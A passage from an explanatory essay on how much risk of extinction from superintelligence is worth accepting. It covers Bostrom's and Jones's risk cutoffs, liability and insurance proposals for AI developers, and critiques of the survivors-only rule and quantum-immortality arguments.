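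Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. He prefers this to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He notes that 170,000 people die every day.

This is a fair objection to anyone who treats refusing AI as safe. But Jones also includes ordinary deaths, and at γ = 2 his cutoff for AI that doubles life expectancy is about 30%. The high acceptable risks come from how much longer people would live after success and how fully the distant years count. A patient who has one year to live, or ten if an operation works, should accept up to a 90% risk of death. The average person has 40 years left, so a 90% risk would be worth accepting only if success meant at least 400 more years of life, with no discounting.

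Both comparisons also assume that failure means death. If failure could be worse than death, the utility of the bad outcome, D, is below zero and the cutoff becomes

(V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ − D).

Without discounting, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49% if the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher risk of getting such an AI.

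### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. Haggstrom says he cares about future generations.

The same formula can include concern for the future. Suppose a person values humanity's survival after their death at some multiple of the value of their own remaining life. They keep this value if society refuses superintelligence or if superintelligence goes well, and lose it if everyone dies.

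| Value of humanity's survival, in remaining lifetimes | Cutoff without discounting | Cutoff at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% |
| 1 | 94% | 28% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.8% |

At a 3% discount rate, a person who cares about humanity's future only as much as their own should accept far less risk than one who doesn't care about it at all. The table assumes that humanity will survive if it refuses AI. But Bostrom rightly points out that other technologies may also cause extinction, and superintelligence could reduce those dangers.

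Bostrom explicitly counts only existing people and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He has since told critics that he wouldn't defend this as the correct view overall, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view. He has also argued that governments usually care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. Haggstrom calls the restriction a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Haggstrom mainly objects to how policymakers might use the paper, and his objection doesn't show a mistake in the calculations. Bostrom says the calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

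### What people want besides a long life

Haggstrom also argues that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and the previous section's pill experiment shows that people refuse hypothetical risks smaller than the ones they take every day. Still, if most people refused after thinking carefully, that would be evidence about their preferences, and a planner would need a good reason to ignore it.

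Bostrom thinks people's concerns for one another roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, while the grandchildren might want it sooner for her sake. Such canceling is plausible for living relatives, but it doesn't apply to a wish for humanity to continue, because people who haven't been born can't have wishes that offset it.

He also warns that people's stated wishes may not match their interests, since they may have false beliefs about the risks or give the answer that others expect. Haggstrom replies that overriding their wishes for this reason is paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to it when radical life extension comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies.

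### From one person to everyone

Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, whereas a patient who accepts a 90% risk of dying in an operation endangers nobody else. The average gain in life expectancy also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction could equally be the expected share of people who die at launch. On that reading, killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile because the average would rise from 40 years to 56, but few people would accept that exchange.

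Jones acknowledges a related problem in his own model. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think the two are not equally bad, which could justify lower cutoffs.

Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but he recognises that groups have conflicting interests. He also warns that attempts to impose a pause could backfire, for example by becoming a permanent ban or by moving the work to less careful developers. These are reasons to doubt that a pause would work well, but they don't explain why a developer may take the risk without people's consent.

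### Evidence for one scale over another

The value of present life, V₀, is estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks. If V₀ were 3 instead of 6, the cutoff risk of death for a 55-fold rise in consumption would be 57% with logarithmic utility and 25% with γ = 2. If it were 10, the cutoffs would be 29% and 9%.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares two measures of what Americans give up for safety. At the official US value of about $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If this had removed the whole risk, the country would have paid about 13 years of GDP per person for each expected death avoided, compared with more than 100 years at the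 official value. The pandemic is only a rough guide because most of the people at risk were old and had fewer years to lose.

Curvature is harder to measure. The post on modifying Jones's model puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, but choices involving ordinary sums can't show what happens after a 55-fold rise. Someone who already consumes $2.2 million a year would be better evidence. To avoid a one-off 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the functions used here imply that this person would permanently give up the following share of their consumption:

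| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 55 times the average | 0.1% | 3.7% | 55% |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. It means a very rich person would give up more than half their spending for life to avoid a risk that the average American ran on the roads every four or five months in 1966. This counts against using γ = 3 for such large gains, just as accepting a 99% risk of extinction for unlimited wealth counts against logarithmic utility. γ may also vary with wealth. Studying what very rich people pay for safety would help, but they may differ from other people in more than their wealth.

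For years of life, Bostrom considers a coin toss that would either double a person's remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He thinks few people would accept it, even with a small bonus. If they counted every year equally, the coin toss would be exactly as good as refusing, and any bonus should persuade them. Two different scales can explain why they refuse:

| Scale | Highest risk worth taking to double 40 years | Highest risk worth taking for 400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years |
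|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, years raised to the power 0.74 | 40% | 82% | 93% |
| 3% discount rate, no other curvature | 23% | 41% | 44% |

Both scales put the acceptable risk of death below 50%, so people would refuse the coin toss on either one. To tell the scales apart, a researcher would have to ask about much longer lives, such as 400 years. Nobody can offer such a life, so the answers would be as hypothetical as the refusals in the pill experiment.

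## When the chooser's loss is smaller than the total loss

A self-interested person who takes a deadly gamble can lose only their own life, no matter how many others die. The risk cutoffs in the previous section mostly weigh the gambler's present life against a better one, so they leave out bystanders who have nothing to gain.

Suppose a gamble will either improve one person's life or kill N people, including the gambler. Everyone's present life is worth V₀. Success raises the gambler's life to V₁ and changes nothing for the others, and death is worth 0. As before, the gambler accepts any risk below 1 − V₀/V₁. If everyone counts equally, refusing is worth N × V₀ and gambling is worth (1 − p) × [V₁ + (N − 1)V₀]. The gamble is then worth taking only if p is below

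(V₁ − V₀) / [V₁ + (N − 1)V₀].

With V₀ = 6 and V₁ = 10, the cutoffs are:

| People at risk | Gambler's own cutoff | Cutoff if everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.07% |
| 8 billion | 40% | 1 in 12 billion |

At a 20% risk to 1,000 people, the gambler expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2. The other 999 expect to lose 1.2 each, or about 1,200 in total.

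A little concern for others narrows the gap considerably. If the gambler values each of the 999 other lives at 1% of their own, their cutoff falls from 40% to 5.7%. Sharing the benefits also narrows it. If success gave everyone a life worth 10, the cutoff would be 40% whether it counted only the gambler or everyone. If the other 999 each got 1% of the gambler's gain, the cutoff that counts everyone would be 0.7%.

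Because of this gap, a safety improvement can do harm. At a 50% risk, the gambler refuses and nobody dies. If a new precaution lowers the risk to 30%, the gambler accepts, and the expected number of deaths among the 1,000 rises from zero to 300.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the more likely extinction is, the less incentive people have to prevent it. In their model, humanity faces a constant yearly probability M of extinction, and each person has a constant yearly probability m of dying from other causes. People discount the future only because of these two risks.

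A selfish person gives a benefit t years away a weight of (1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t. Both risks lower the weight in the same way because either one would end the person's consumption. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants gives it a weight of (1 − M)^t, as long as each death in the family is matched by a birth.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" perspective. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death. The table shows the weight of a benefit 50 years away if m starts at 2% and the lineage keeps exactly half its genes at each birth.

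| Whose benefit counts | No extinction risk | Extra 1% yearly risk of one's own death | Extra 1% yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 36% | 22% | 22% |
| One's genetic lineage | 60% | 47% | 37% |
| A family of constant size | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to fear extinction will become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. But their model doesn't include prevention, because it treats M as a fixed number that nobody can change. They concede that people might support a measure they believed would lower M, and this exception covers most of the reasons anyone would have for paying for prevention.

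We can check the claim by letting a selfish person change M. Their remaining life expectancy is about 1/(m + M) years. For someone with Bostrom's average of 40 years left without extinction risk, the benefits of prevention are:

| Yearly extinction risk | Years left | Years gained by removing the whole risk | Years gained by cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
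| 1% | 28.6 | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 26.7 | 0.18 |

The paradox holds for small reductions of a fixed size, because someone who avoids a little of the danger will probably die from what remains. It also holds for slow projects. At a 5% yearly risk, humanity has a 21% chance of surviving long enough to use a defence that takes 30 years to build. But the incentive to remove the danger altogether increases as the danger grows.

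The paradox also does little to explain why governments neglect extinction. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians seem to act as if M were about zero. If so, fear of extinction can't be making them impatient. Even a politician who believed the yearly risk was 0.1% would add only 0.1 percentage points to their discount rate, and the rates in macroeconomic models are typically around 5%.

### Liability stops at the injurer's assets

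Courts can narrow the gap between private and total loss by making people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this fails when the harm is larger than the injurer's wealth. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since they can't pay more than they have. If an accident has probability p and causes harm h, an injurer with assets y expects to pay

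p × (the smaller of y and h).

Suppose a power company with assets of $100 million wants to build a nuclear plant that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but the company expects to pay only $1 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on making it safe.

The second problem is less severe if the company is liable only when it has been careless. Suppose a precaution costs $700,000 and halves the risk. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for any accident it causes, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 and the company doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution frees the company from liability and saves it $1 million, so it takes the precaution. But it still has too much reason to build the plant, since a careful company pays nothing for accidents.

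Extinction is the extreme case. It leaves no victims to sue and no court to hear them, so the expected payment is zero even for the richest company. The people who run the company still risk their own lives, but they have no financial reason to consider anyone else's.

### Insurance before the harm

One remedy is to make people buy liability insurance before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

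Whether they also become more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If it can, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the person $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would have saved only $100 in expected liability. If it can't, the premium stays the same however careful the person is, and compulsory insurance can make them less careful than they would be without insurance.

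The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, which doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful. But this excludes some people who should be allowed to go ahead. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000.

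*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could cover all or most of a $20 billion AI liability. At $10 million per life, $20 billion would cover 2,000 deaths. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends capping developers' liability well above what they could pay themselves and requiring them to carry insurance. A company's liability already ends in practice when its money runs out, so a cap above that amount doesn't reduce what the company itself would pay.

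Private insurance can't price the risk of extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Competition would push the premium for extinction cover towards zero, however likely extinction was. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that such risks are uninsurable, but argues that precautions against smaller disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction where the two risks are correlated.

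### A charge on risk itself

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government charge developers for each large training run according to the risk it creates. He calls this insurance but also describes it as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. Since developers pay in advance, it doesn't matter that nobody could collect from them after extinction. Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't compensate anyone then either.

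The difficulty is deciding how much to charge. Counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States at $10 million each, the expected loss from a training run would be:

| Added risk of killing everyone | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $3.4 million |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | $34 trillion |

A developer might hardly notice the first of these charges, while the last exceeds annual US GDP and would amount to a ban. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight in the 2022 tournament, so charges based on them would too.

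Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Like reciprocal scoring, it allows payment without waiting to see whether the disaster happens, and it encourages respondents to be honest only if they expect most others to be honest.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their own charges. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own charge, but the developer could then exaggerate the risk to make its competitors pay more. He would also make sure most respondents were independent experts, and fine anyone who colluded. He admits the method needs more testing.

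Even an imperfect charge would probably do better than the fees the US government set for nuclear plants. Each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so running a plant more carefully didn't lower its fee.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of an uninsurable disaster when a smaller, related accident occurs. Courts would do this by adding *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation for the victims.

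Suppose a company creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The company should expect to pay $1 billion in damages for near misses, so the award has to be $1 billion divided by the probability of a near miss:

| Probability of a near miss | Damages needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

If near misses are rare, the damages are too large for the company to pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. If the disaster would come without warning, no one ever has a case to bring. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

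Companies could also learn to prevent near misses without making the disaster less likely. Weil concedes this is a real danger in the comments on his summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also help prevent the large one. The condition is sensible, but a court would need to understand the technology very well to apply it.

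Existing US law doesn't allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts have the power to change this but that legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislators could also announce the rule before the first accident, which courts can't do. Trout objects that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that related accidents may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates would be erratic. He also suspects that companies would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on good safety research.

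Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. A company that underestimated the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. This could help with disasters that insurers might have to pay for, but an insurer has no more financial reason than the developer to worry about extinction.

Direct regulation avoids many of these problems because the government can enforce it while everyone is alive. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Shavell points out that regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the danger, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the risk it creates. For extinction risks, charges and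 damages depend just as much on understanding the danger, since someone has to estimate the risk to set them.

### How much prevention self-interest justifies

A small share of a huge loss can still be worth a lot to prevent. Jones calculates how much people should spend to reduce extinction risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. If s is the share of income they spend on prevention, the best choice satisfies

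s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it. Jones values the average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

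His main model gives a much higher figure. In this model, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. People should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the risk were 0.5%. Contrary to the paradox of doom, a higher risk here justifies more spending, because the spending reduces the risk.

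Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available:

| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations where it is best to spend nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk between 0% and 2% | 8.1% | 33% |
| Some concern for future generations | 18.4% | 15% |
| Selfish, risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 13% |

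The averages depend heavily on guesses about effectiveness. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. Jones ends his slides by asking what evidence there is about this share. The slides also repeat the 1.8% calculation with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, which gives the same answer.

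A selfish individual in Jones's model still has almost no reason to contribute to prevention alone. Jones assumes that everyone spends the same amount. With his main parameter values, if everyone gives the first dollar, each person gets about $3 of benefit in return. If only one of 340 million people gives a dollar, that person gets about a millionth of a cent of benefit. Self-interest therefore justifies voting for a tax to fund prevention but not donating to it, and it gives an AI developer little reason to pay for everyone else's safety.

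Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for governments. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined as independent risks, these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population of up to 9 billion, each person's risk of dying in one is at least

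5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1% per decade.

This is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. By Jones's figures in the previous section, removing all of it would be worth about $100,000 to each person. Ord's figures are one person's judgments, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. If the risk from AI were 1% instead of 10%, each person's risk of dying would still be about 0.5% per decade.

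Shulman and Thornley count only the interests of people alive today because they want a policy that voters would accept. If governments treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this, and Shulman and Thornley expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

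A national government still faces a smaller version of the gambler's problem. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only its own citizens leaves out about 96% of the lives that extinction would end.

### Are expected deaths the right measure?

Like Jones's model of AI, the cutoff that counts everyone equally treats a small chance of killing everybody as equivalent to the certain deaths of a smaller number of people. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) asks whether this comparison is right. Before the RHIC particle collider began running in the United States, some people worried that it might create a hypothetical "killer strangelet" particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the probability of this over ten years was below 2 in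 100 million, and called this a safe bound.

If the risk that the collider would kill everyone was at most 2 in 100 million, the expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive were at most 120. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replies that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He stresses that 2 in 100 million is an upper limit, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct.

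A 2-in-100-million risk of death can understandably seem either negligible or serious. It is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and at $10 million per life, avoiding it is worth 20 cents per person. Few people would worry about 20 cents, but for 6 billion people the total is $1.2 billion.

Kent thinks expected deaths, if anything, understate how bad the risk is. He assumes that killing 6 billion people is at least 6 billion times as bad as killing one, and that society should be averse to risk. A small chance of killing everyone is then at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. A self-interested person would see no difference between the two if the 120 victims were chosen at random, so Kent's argument depends on some loss beyond the individual deaths, such as the loss of human culture or of future generations.

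He compares the collider with British rules on radioactive waste, which allow a yearly risk of at most one in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. Applied to the whole population, the same standard would limit the yearly risk of extinction to about 1 in 10¹⁵ (a million billion).

One objection is that this ignores the benefits of taking the risk. If an experiment were worth one cent to each person and a life were valued at $10 million, the experiment would justify a risk of one in a billion, a million times Kent's limit. Kent accepts that benefits could justify a higher risk, but says the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking.

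Kent rejects the argument that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which he puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year, because a natural danger doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

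Kent would also count future people. If about 10 billion people lived at any one time for the next billion years, each for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. This lowers his limit to 1 in 10²² per year. It also creates the problem that Shulman and Thornley want to avoid, because at $10 million per life, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth $1 trillion.

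## Counting only the outcomes one survives

Self-interested gamblers leave other people's deaths out of their calculations. Some people argue that gamblers should also leave out their own deaths, since they will never experience them. Under the resulting *survivors-only rule*, gamblers consider only the outcomes they survive and choose the act with the highest average utility among those.

The survivors-only rule works when no act changes the risk of death, which is why it is tempting. In the $900 bet on the end of the world, the terminal utility D cancelled, so the best act was whichever was better for a survivor. When acts do change the risk, D no longer cancels, but the rule still compares only how well a survivor would do.

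### The hidden value of death

As before, the expected utility of an act a with a fatal risk p is

(1 − p)·u(a) + p·D.

The survivors-only rule drops the second term and divides the first by the probability of survival, which leaves u(a), the average utility for a survivor. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer if D equals u(a):

(1 − p)·u(a) + p·u(a) = u(a).

The rule therefore values death exactly as highly as the average outcome for someone who survives the same act. If an act pays every survivor a million dollars, dying in the attempt counts as much as living and receiving the money, and doubling the prize also raises the value assigned to death.

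Someone who counts only the outcomes they survive will accept any risk of death, short of certain death, for any gain. Suppose present life has a utility of 6, death has a utility of 0, and a small raise would increase the utility of life to 6.01. If the raise comes with a 99.9% risk of death, its expected utility is about 0.006, so someone who counts every outcome refuses it. Someone who counts only the outcomes they survive compares 6.01 with 6 and accepts. If death is certain, there are no surviving outcomes to average, and the formula divides zero by zero.

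A person who counts only the outcomes they survive won't pay for safety. If they have an illness that kills half of its victims, they will refuse to spend one cent on a cure, because buying it would leave them a cent poorer in every outcome they count.

The rule can even favour replacing a good outcome with death. Suppose a patient can choose between two treatments. Full recovery has a utility of 10. Partial recovery has a utility of 6 and still leaves the patient with a life well worth living.

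| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death | Survivors-only score | Expected utility with D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Treatment B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10 | 5 |

Treatment B is the same as treatment A, except that it kills the patient in cases where A would have brought a partial recovery. B gets the higher survivors-only score because partial recoveries no longer lower its average.

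### Is death nothing to us?

The oldest argument for ignoring one's own death comes from Epicurus's *Letter to Menoeceus*. All good and evil lie in sensation, and sensation ends with death, so death is of no concern to us. In the version of the letter in *Vitae philosophorum*, Diogenes Laertius's collection of philosophers' lives, Epicurus adds that death is absent while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it arrives. He also thinks it foolish to be pained by the prospect of something that will cause no pain when it arrives.

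Even if Epicurus is right that being dead is neither good nor bad, the survivors-only rule doesn't follow. If zero stands for the absence of all good and evil, his premise gives death a utility of 0, while a good life has a utility above 0. The rule would be justified only if death were as good as living on.

Thomas Nagel gave the best-known reply to Epicurus in his 1970 essay *Death*. He argued that death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had, whatever being dead is like. David Papineau makes a similar point about utilities in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*. He argues that if an outcome is valuable because it contains my future experiences, an outcome without them must be worth less. Expected utility depends only on such comparisons, so it doesn't matter whether death is bad in itself.

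An Epicurean can answer that deprivation needs a victim, and that once someone is dead there is nobody to be deprived. This is a real puzzle about when the harm of death occurs, but a person can decide without solving it. The chooser is alive when comparing the two futures and can prefer the one with more good life in it. People can also care about things they will never experience. Papineau's example is someone who wants a secret garden to flourish after their death, though no conscious being will ever enjoy it.

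Epicurus's advice not to fear death may still be good, because someone can follow it completely and still take precautions against dying, such as looking both ways before crossing a road.

A stricter Epicurean might have no preference between living on and dying painlessly. For this person D would be 6, the utility of present life, and ordinary expected utility would also recommend taking any risk of death short of certainty for any gain. Hardly anyone has such preferences, since people routinely pay to avoid small risks of death. Under the survivors-only rule, a 1% risk of death and a 99% risk are equally good if the prize is the same, but even this Epicurean would prefer the 1% risk, because dying means missing the prize.

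### The many-worlds argument

A more recent argument for the rule comes from quantum physics. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The branches have different weights, and the *Born rule* connects these weights to the probabilities physicists observe in experiments.

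If someone's life depended on a quantum measurement, there would be a branch in which they survived. The physicist Max Tegmark claimed in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997) that the person would be certain to experience survival, because only a survivor has any perceptions afterwards. He also pointed out that after repeated risks, other people would see the person dead in almost all branches. He has since said that the argument would not apply to most real accidents and causes of death.

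In a 2001 lecture, the philosopher David Lewis similarly concluded that people should disregard the branches in which they die and base their expectations on the others, according to a summary by the University of Manchester. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his main reason, that nobody should expect the experience of being dead "because there is no such experience".

Lewis found this frightening. If people always survive in some branch, they might go on living through every injury and illness without ever recovering. Papineau notes that Lewis considered this a reason to wish the theory was false, though not a reason to believe it was. In *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, Lenart (2019) argues that we almost certainly have nothing to worry about, even if a person's identity extends across branches.

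The many-worlds interpretation doesn't imply that people should expect to survive. Nobody experiences being dead, but this doesn't mean that a person who takes a fatal risk will have some other experience instead. *Expecting Immortality* argues, in reply to Lewis, that people can simply not expect any further experiences.

The weights of the branches also matter. With a 50% risk of death, the person has no future in branches that carry half the total weight. One can conclude that survival is certain only by discarding those branches and counting the remaining half as the whole. This is the same division by the probability of survival that produces the survivors-only rule.

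Papineau calls this step "premature renormalization". He was answering the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who argued in 2000 that believers in a version of many worlds should accept a fatal risk if refusing it might bring some lesser harm. A survivor can say afterwards that the probability of having survived is 100%, but the person has to decide using the probability before the decision, which is still 50%. Similarly, a patient who wakes up after a dangerous operation knows that they survived, but that doesn't make the operation any less dangerous.

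The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* also concludes that believers in the interpretation should refuse a fatal gamble for money. It recommends that they care about all their future worlds in proportion to the worlds' weights, and the worlds in which they are dead have far more total weight than the one in which they are alive and rich. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls the belief in certain survival a fallacy and blames it on confusion about how probability works in a theory where every outcome occurs.

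A person who acted on Tegmark's claim would face the same risk of death as anybody else who took the gamble, and their family would face the same risk of losing them.

The argument would be stronger if branches existed only where somebody was conscious of them, because there would then be no branch in which the person was dead and nobody else was conscious. Some philosophers have suggested that minds are needed to divide reality into branches, but Papineau points out that the many-worlds interpretation doesn't require this, and that other people's minds could sustain a branch in which one person had died. He adds that a theory with no mindless branches would imply that an act likely to destroy all sentient life is not dangerous.

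### A narrower defence

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends a limited version of the survivors-only rule, under which people may care about bereaved relatives in every branch but consider only the branches they survive when thinking about their own experience. The paper distinguishes between asking what will happen and asking what one's successors will experience. It compares the second question to asking what sort of home one could provide for a child, which nobody answers by considering futures in which they have no children.

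The comparison shows where the rule goes wrong. A person choosing between two homes for a future child can ignore the childless futures, but a person deciding whether to have a child can't. Similarly, only what survivors will experience matters in a choice between acts with equal risks, but when the act also affects whether there will be a survivor, that effect matters too.

The paper concedes that, to an outside observer, people who follow the rule are more inclined to risk their lives for trivial gains. It replies that this criticism assumes they ought to care about surviving in every branch, when they may care only about surviving in at least one. No calculation can refute someone who has that preference. But the physicist Sean Carroll, whose view the paper discusses, observes that the prospect of sudden death itself upsets many people. Those people have a reason to count the branches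 in which they die, even if things go well in the others.

Even this defence can persuade only someone who believes in many worlds. The paper rejects the simpler argument that death doesn't matter because nobody experiences it, since that argument would apply equally well in a single world.

Physicists and philosophers also disagree about whether the many-worlds interpretation can make sense of probability. Papineau (2004) argues in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* that it can, and better than the orthodox view does. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that there is no way to obtain the Born rule within the interpretation. If they are right, the interpretation can't account for the experimental results that support quantum mechanics, so it would be a poor reason to expect any outcome, including survival.

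### Doubling or dying, again and again

People who count only the outcomes they survive accept a favourable gamble that could kill them every time someone offers it. People who maximize ordinary expected utility can do the same if their utility rises in proportion to their wealth.

In a hypothetical game, each round has a 51% chance of doubling the player's wealth and a 49% chance of killing them. The average in the last column counts dead players as having no wealth.

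| Rounds | Wealth if alive | Chance of being alive | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the start | 51% | 1.02 times the start |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.5% | 1.10 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.12% | 1.22 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 0.00014% | 1.49 times |

After ten rounds, about 839 of every 840 players are dead. The one survivor has 1,024 times their starting wealth, which alone brings the average across all players, living and dead, to 1.22 times the starting wealth.

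Suppose a player's utility equals their wealth w and death has a utility of 0. Another round is worth 0.51 × 2w, or 1.02w, compared with w for stopping. The calculation is the same after every win, so the player should always continue. But this leaves them with no best plan, because stopping after 20 rounds is better than stopping after 19, and 21 is better still, while a player who never stops is certain to die eventually without spending any of the money.

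This player also regards death as no worse than losing all their money. Someone who uses the logarithmic scale from the earlier sections values life much more highly. Their utility is 6 + ln w, with w measured as a multiple of their starting wealth, so present life is worth 6 and death 0. The first round is worth

0.51 × (6 + ln 2) = 0.51 × 6.69 = 3.41,

so they refuse it. Their risk cutoff for a doubling, which starts at about 10%, would fall to about 5% after ten doublings, because they would have more to lose and another doubling would add no more utility than the first.

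### What a dead player can no longer do

Calculating one round at a time omits any later opportunities the player would lose by dying. Economists call the expected utility of these opportunities the *continuation value*.

It can reverse a decision. Suppose a worker has ten shifts left and chooses between a safe and a dangerous job before each one. A safe shift adds 1 to the worker's utility. A dangerous shift adds 1.5 if the worker survives, but has a 10% risk of death, which adds nothing and ends the sequence. If R is the continuation value after this shift, the two choices are worth:

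- Safe: 1 + R
- Dangerous: 0.9 × (1.5 + R) = 1.35 + 0.9R

The dangerous job is better only if R is below 3.5. We find R for each shift by working backwards from the last one.

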